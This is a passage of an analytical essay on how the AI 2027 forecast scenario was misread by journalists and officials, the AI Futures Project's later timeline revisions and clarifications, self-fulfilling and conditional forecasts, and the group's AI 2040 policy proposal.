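Some readers also assumed that the story came out of the timelines model, but the team had written the two side by side and used the model mainly to check that 2027 was plausible. Lifland estimated that the model had received about 5% as much effort as the story. People who trusted the story because they thought it was based on the model were therefore giving it too much credit. Nor had critics shown that the events in the story were implausible by finding errors in the model.

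The group counted almost a million visitors to the website in the first few weeks. Lifland told AXRP that the response was far larger than he had expected, at about the 90th percentile of his predictions. He thought the name had led people to focus on the date more than the team had anticipated. Some fixed on exactly 2027, while others were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the authors' median. He still believed many readers had taken the right general message, that powerful AI could arrive quickly. He was disappointed that so few had written the good alternative scenarios the team had hoped for.

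Newspapers soon presented the scenario as a plain prediction. The New York Times ran Douthat (2025), *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination".

### What the vice president took from it

Later that month Ross Douthat interviewed the US vice president, JD Vance, who said he had read the paper by Douthat's earlier guest. The blogger thezvi quoted the exchange that followed in *AI #117*. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know. He worried that China might not pause too, and that Americans would then be under the control of Chinese AI.

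Vance didn't seem to have adopted the scenario's timetable. In the same interview, he expected relatively slow change and thought automation would leave truck drivers better rested and better paid. In *AI 2027*, AI surpasses humans in every field within about two and a half years of that conversation. He seems to have accepted that AI could be dangerous, and he saw it as a race against China, but he didn't expect anything like the economic upheaval in the story.

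People who wanted a pause disagreed about whether Vance's answer was a success for *AI 2027*. thezvi found it better than he had expected, because Vance seemed willing to consider a pause if China joined. Some readers thought the scenario had failed if an official still saw a pause mainly as a way to lose the race. Others pointed out that American officials had treated new technology as a contest with China for years before *AI 2027*. Vance's answer is consistent with all three views. There is no published record of what he thought before he read the scenario, so the interview isn't enough to tell how much the scenario changed his mind.

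### An official postponement

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote online that AI was progressing somewhat more slowly than in the AI 2027 scenario. He added that the group's timelines were already longer than 2027 when it published the scenario, and that he now said "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the scenario, reported this as an official change of schedule in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. In Marcus's own description, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan was angry and felt misled.

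Marcus argued that the United States had built its AI policy, and much of its economy, around a fantasy. He also thought stories like *AI 2027* worked as advertising for OpenAI and Anthropic, which can raise more money if investors believe that artificial general intelligence is close. He offered little evidence that the scenario had shaped policy. He had noticed some of its themes reappearing in Washington, and he believed the White House took its cues from podcasts that had featured it. Before *AI 2027* came out, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted artificial general intelligence within five years, so officials could have picked up the idea from them.

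Marcus was right that a detailed scenario almost never comes true exactly as written, and the authors would have agreed. But he replaced their uncertainty with a much firmer forecast of his own, that artificial general intelligence would not arrive during Donald Trump's second term. Early in 2026 Kokotajlo still put the chance that it would at 28%. Marcus also wrote that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that it probably wouldn't arrive this decade, but Kokotajlo's median of around 2030 implies a roughly even chance that it will.

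On 22 November, Kokotajlo and his colleagues responded to the confusion by adding a note to the front page of *AI 2027* that gave the same explanation as the footnote.

### One update and several delays

The note didn't prevent a second round of press coverage. The AI Futures Project released its new model at the end of December, and in January 2026 newspapers reported a new date for the end of the world. The Daily Mirror promised to reveal exactly how long humanity had left. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* described a revised "doom timeline" with 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. The article also quoted Kokotajlo's remark that the group's timelines had been longer than 2027 at publication, which should have warned readers against simply comparing the two dates.

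Caveats tended to disappear as the story spread. The Romanian channel Antena 3 relayed The Guardian's version under the headline *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* ("The end is coming later, AI will no longer destroy the world soon"), though the article explained that 2027 had been an estimate of the most likely date and that other members of the team had expected a later one. Non-subscribers to the Irish Examiner could read only that an expert had rolled back his timeline for AI doom, because the rest of *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* was behind a paywall.

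On 27 January the AI Futures Project published a clarification that listed three kinds of mistake:

- Some articles implied that the group had been confident about 2027.
- Some compared its old mode with a new median, or with a single run of the new model.
- Some attributed Lifland's results to Kokotajlo.

How far Kokotajlo's forecast of artificial general intelligence had moved depends on which numbers a reader compares:

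| Comparison | April 2025 | Early 2026 | Apparent delay |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mode with mode | 2027 | 2028 or 2029 | 1 to 2 years |
| Median with median | 2028 | End of 2030 | 2 to 3 years |
| Old mode with new median | 2027 | End of 2030 | 3 to 4 years |

The 2034 date for superintelligence came from one run of the model with Lifland's inputs. Comparing it with the scenario's date of December 2027 suggests a delay of more than six years, but the 2027 date reflected Kokotajlo's view, and Lifland had always expected AI later than Kokotajlo did.

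The group was partly responsible. It conceded that it hadn't displayed its new mode or its old medians very prominently. Its website also opened with a forecast based on Lifland's inputs. The group explained this in text beside the graph, but journalists attributed the numbers to Kokotajlo, who was better known. The group has since made Kokotajlo's inputs the default.

Some of the coverage was more careful. In *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, an article for a Japanese trade publication, the editor 一色 (2026) warned that the dates were representative values from a probability model and might not come true. He found the original scenario closer to fortune-telling than to technological forecasting, but advised readers to use the new model as a thought experiment about what they and their organisations would do. The headline still gave 2031 as the date for artificial general intelligence, although the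 model gave it for AC, which only has to automate coding.

In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier and subtitled the announcement "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" In November its forecast for AI that can replace human AI researchers returned to 2027.

### When publishing a number changes it

A forecast about people, or a journalist's misreport of one, can affect what happens because readers can act on it, unlike a forecast of an eclipse. The sociologist Robert Merton called a prediction self-fulfilling if people make it true by believing it. For example, a bank fails if enough customers expect it to and withdraw their money. Belief can also make a prediction self-defeating, as when people avoid a road after hearing a forecast of heavy traffic.

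Suppose a forecaster publishes a probability *q* that dangerous AI will arrive by 2028. If a higher number makes governments more cautious, the true probability might be:

*p* = 0.6 − 0.5*q*

A forecaster who expects nobody to react to the forecast would publish a probability of 60%. But governments would respond, and the true probability would fall to 30%. If the forecaster published 30% instead, governments would do less, and the probability would rise to 45%. Only a forecast of 40% would stay correct, because the governments' response to it would leave the probability at 40%.

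If the same number instead makes companies race, the true probability might be:

*p* = 0.3 + 0.5*q*

An event might have a 30% chance of happening if no forecast were published. Publishing a forecast of 30% would raise the chance to 45%, and only a forecast of 60% would match the chance after its own publication. A forecaster who published 60% would score well on an event that publication had made twice as likely.

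The economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that a public forecast can be correct even if people react to it, as long as the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. A sudden reaction can make a correct forecast impossible. For example, if governments stop AI development whenever the published figure exceeds 50%, the true probability might be 20% when they stop it and 70% when they don't. Publishing 70% would then make the true probability 20%, and publishing 20% would make it 70%, so no published figure would be correct.

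In a race with a similar threshold, two different forecasts can both be accurate. Suppose companies speed up only when the published probability exceeds 50%, and the true probability is 30% if they don't speed up and 70% if they do. Forecasts of 30% and 70% would then both be accurate, so the forecaster can't choose between them on accuracy alone, although publishing 70% would lead to a much more dangerous world.

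Real forecasters don't know how people will react, and most have too few readers to matter this much. *Report 9* is at least one plausible example of the warning effect, since Britain introduced its lockdown a week later, but ministers were also watching hospitals in Italy fill up. The evidence that short AI timelines cause a race is weaker. Marcus explains how it could happen in his argument about fundraising, and Vance's answer shows that at least one powerful reader thinks in terms of a race, but neither shows that *AI 2027* made anybody develop AI faster.

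### Scoring a forecast that comes with a condition

Forecasters can deal with such reactions by predicting what will happen if people don't react, as Ferguson's team did for the epidemic. Since August 2026, Lifland and colleagues have similarly assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Such conditions have become common elsewhere. In November, for example, thezvi wrote in *AI #195* that superintelligent AI researchers might arrive within a year "if trends continue and we don't slow down".

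Such a forecast is hard to score even when the forecaster is honest. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives AC a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development. Out of 100 imaginary worlds, AC is then on course to arrive by that date in 60. Governments are most likely to act where progress looks alarmingly fast. If they slow development in half of those 60 worlds and in none of the other 40, that leaves 70 worlds where nobody slowed it. AC arrives by the end of 2028 in 30 of these, or 43%. The forecaster would look much too confident, because governments stepped in where the forecast was about to come true.

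The score can also be too generous if a forecaster counts AC arriving on time during a slowdown as a success, but uses the slowdown as a reason to exclude the forecast when AC doesn't arrive.

People will also disagree about whether a slowdown has happened. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next training run would delay dangerous AI by only a few days. A strict reader could say that the condition of no slowdown had already failed. It would be sensible to ignore so small a delay, but somebody has to decide how large a delay counts as a slowdown, preferably before anyone knows the outcome.

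A forecaster can avoid much of this by also publishing the chance of a slowdown and the probability of AC if there is one. Suppose these are 25% and 10%. The overall probability of AC by the end of 2028 is then:

0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 47.5%

Anyone can score this number whatever governments do, so forecasters couldn't use politics as an excuse afterwards. The score still wouldn't show whether a wrong forecast came from a mistake about technology or about politics.

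### AI 2040, a plan with a date

In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published a second long scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. In the announcement, the group called it a recommendation and not a prediction. *AI 2027* had stated on its front page that it was not a recommendation and that its goal was predictive accuracy. In the new scenario, the American and Chinese governments intervene to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

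In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander called the plan a wish list. The American government makes only good choices in the story, while every other country acts in its own interest, including by trying to cheat. He hoped people would treat the plan as a minimum standard, so that a voter who heard a politician's proposal for AI could ask where it would lead and whether that was at least as good as Plan A.

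Most reporters seem to have understood that the document was a proposal. Axios' *First look* called it a prescription, and the news site Semafor reported that the group was advocating cooperation between the US and China. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) also presented it as a proposal when introducing a podcast interview with Kokotajlo. The 2040 in the title apparently didn't lead reporters to write that the group now expected superintelligence in that year.

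Readers argued about whether anyone would carry out the plan. Semafor compared it to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly put aside politics and greed. In the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader doubted that such a strange document could persuade policymakers. Another, commenting on the group's announcement, thought the group had overlooked a likely alternative, in which the US government takes over the AI companies. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen.

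These objections are at least about the plan. It would be a mistake, though, to think that calling something a recommendation removes the forecasts from it. Astral Codex Ten reports several that the plan relies on:

- China would agree to joint regulation, partly because it is behind in the race.
- Inspectors could find about 98.5% of the world's existing AI chips.
- A secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion.

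If the last estimate were two years instead of ten, the countries couldn't safely spend a decade developing AI slowly. Readers who judge *AI 2040* only by the appeal of its goals would miss this, much as readers of *AI 2027* missed its footnote.

Some people still misremembered *AI 2027* after the second scenario was published. Semafor summed it up as a prediction that humanity wouldn't survive if AI progress continued unchecked. Semafor didn't mention that the scenario has two endings, or that its authors had been unsure whether AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone. Lifland told AXRP he put the chance of that below 50%.

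### What seems to have helped

The clearest improvement came from describing *AI 2040* as a recommendation in the first lines of its announcement. But an international treaty on AI looks like a proposal with or without that label, and the group had spent a year publicly correcting misunderstandings. A handful of articles is too few to show how much of the improvement came from the label.

Changing the website's default forecast should help too, because journalists who overlook the text beside the graph and credit the numbers to Kokotajlo will now be right. They may still mistake the date from a single run for the median of many runs. Nobody has published a count of errors before and after the change.

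Explanations that readers had to look for did little to prevent misreadings. People treated 2027 as the authors' median despite the footnote, and the January headlines appeared despite the note added in November. A table giving the mode and median for every forecast, in the same format each time, would have made a correct comparison much easier. The group published something like this only in its clarification, after the articles had appeared.

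Offering several futures without probabilities, as CFG did, makes it harder for a newspaper to report a single date. But the history of RCP8.5 suggests that people may then treat the most dramatic scenario as the most likely. Hausfather and Peters's remedy was to tell readers which scenarios were unlikely. That requires some judgement about probability, which CFG deliberately left out.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's clarification suggested using standard phrases for different probabilities. Experiments give this idea only partial support. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked volunteers what phrases such as "very likely" meant to them. Their answers varied a great deal and were often closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numbers next to the phrases brought people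 closer to the intended meaning. But readers of *AI 2027* already had a number and misunderstood what it stood for, a problem that such experiments don't test.

The year in the title may also have attracted many of those readers. If *AI 2027* had been given a vaguer title, fewer people might have misread its date, but Vance might never have opened it. Researchers could show different readers the same forecast as a single year, a median with an interval, or a full curve, then ask them how likely the event is by 2027 and what they would do about it. That would measure how well each version informs people, but not how many would choose to read it.
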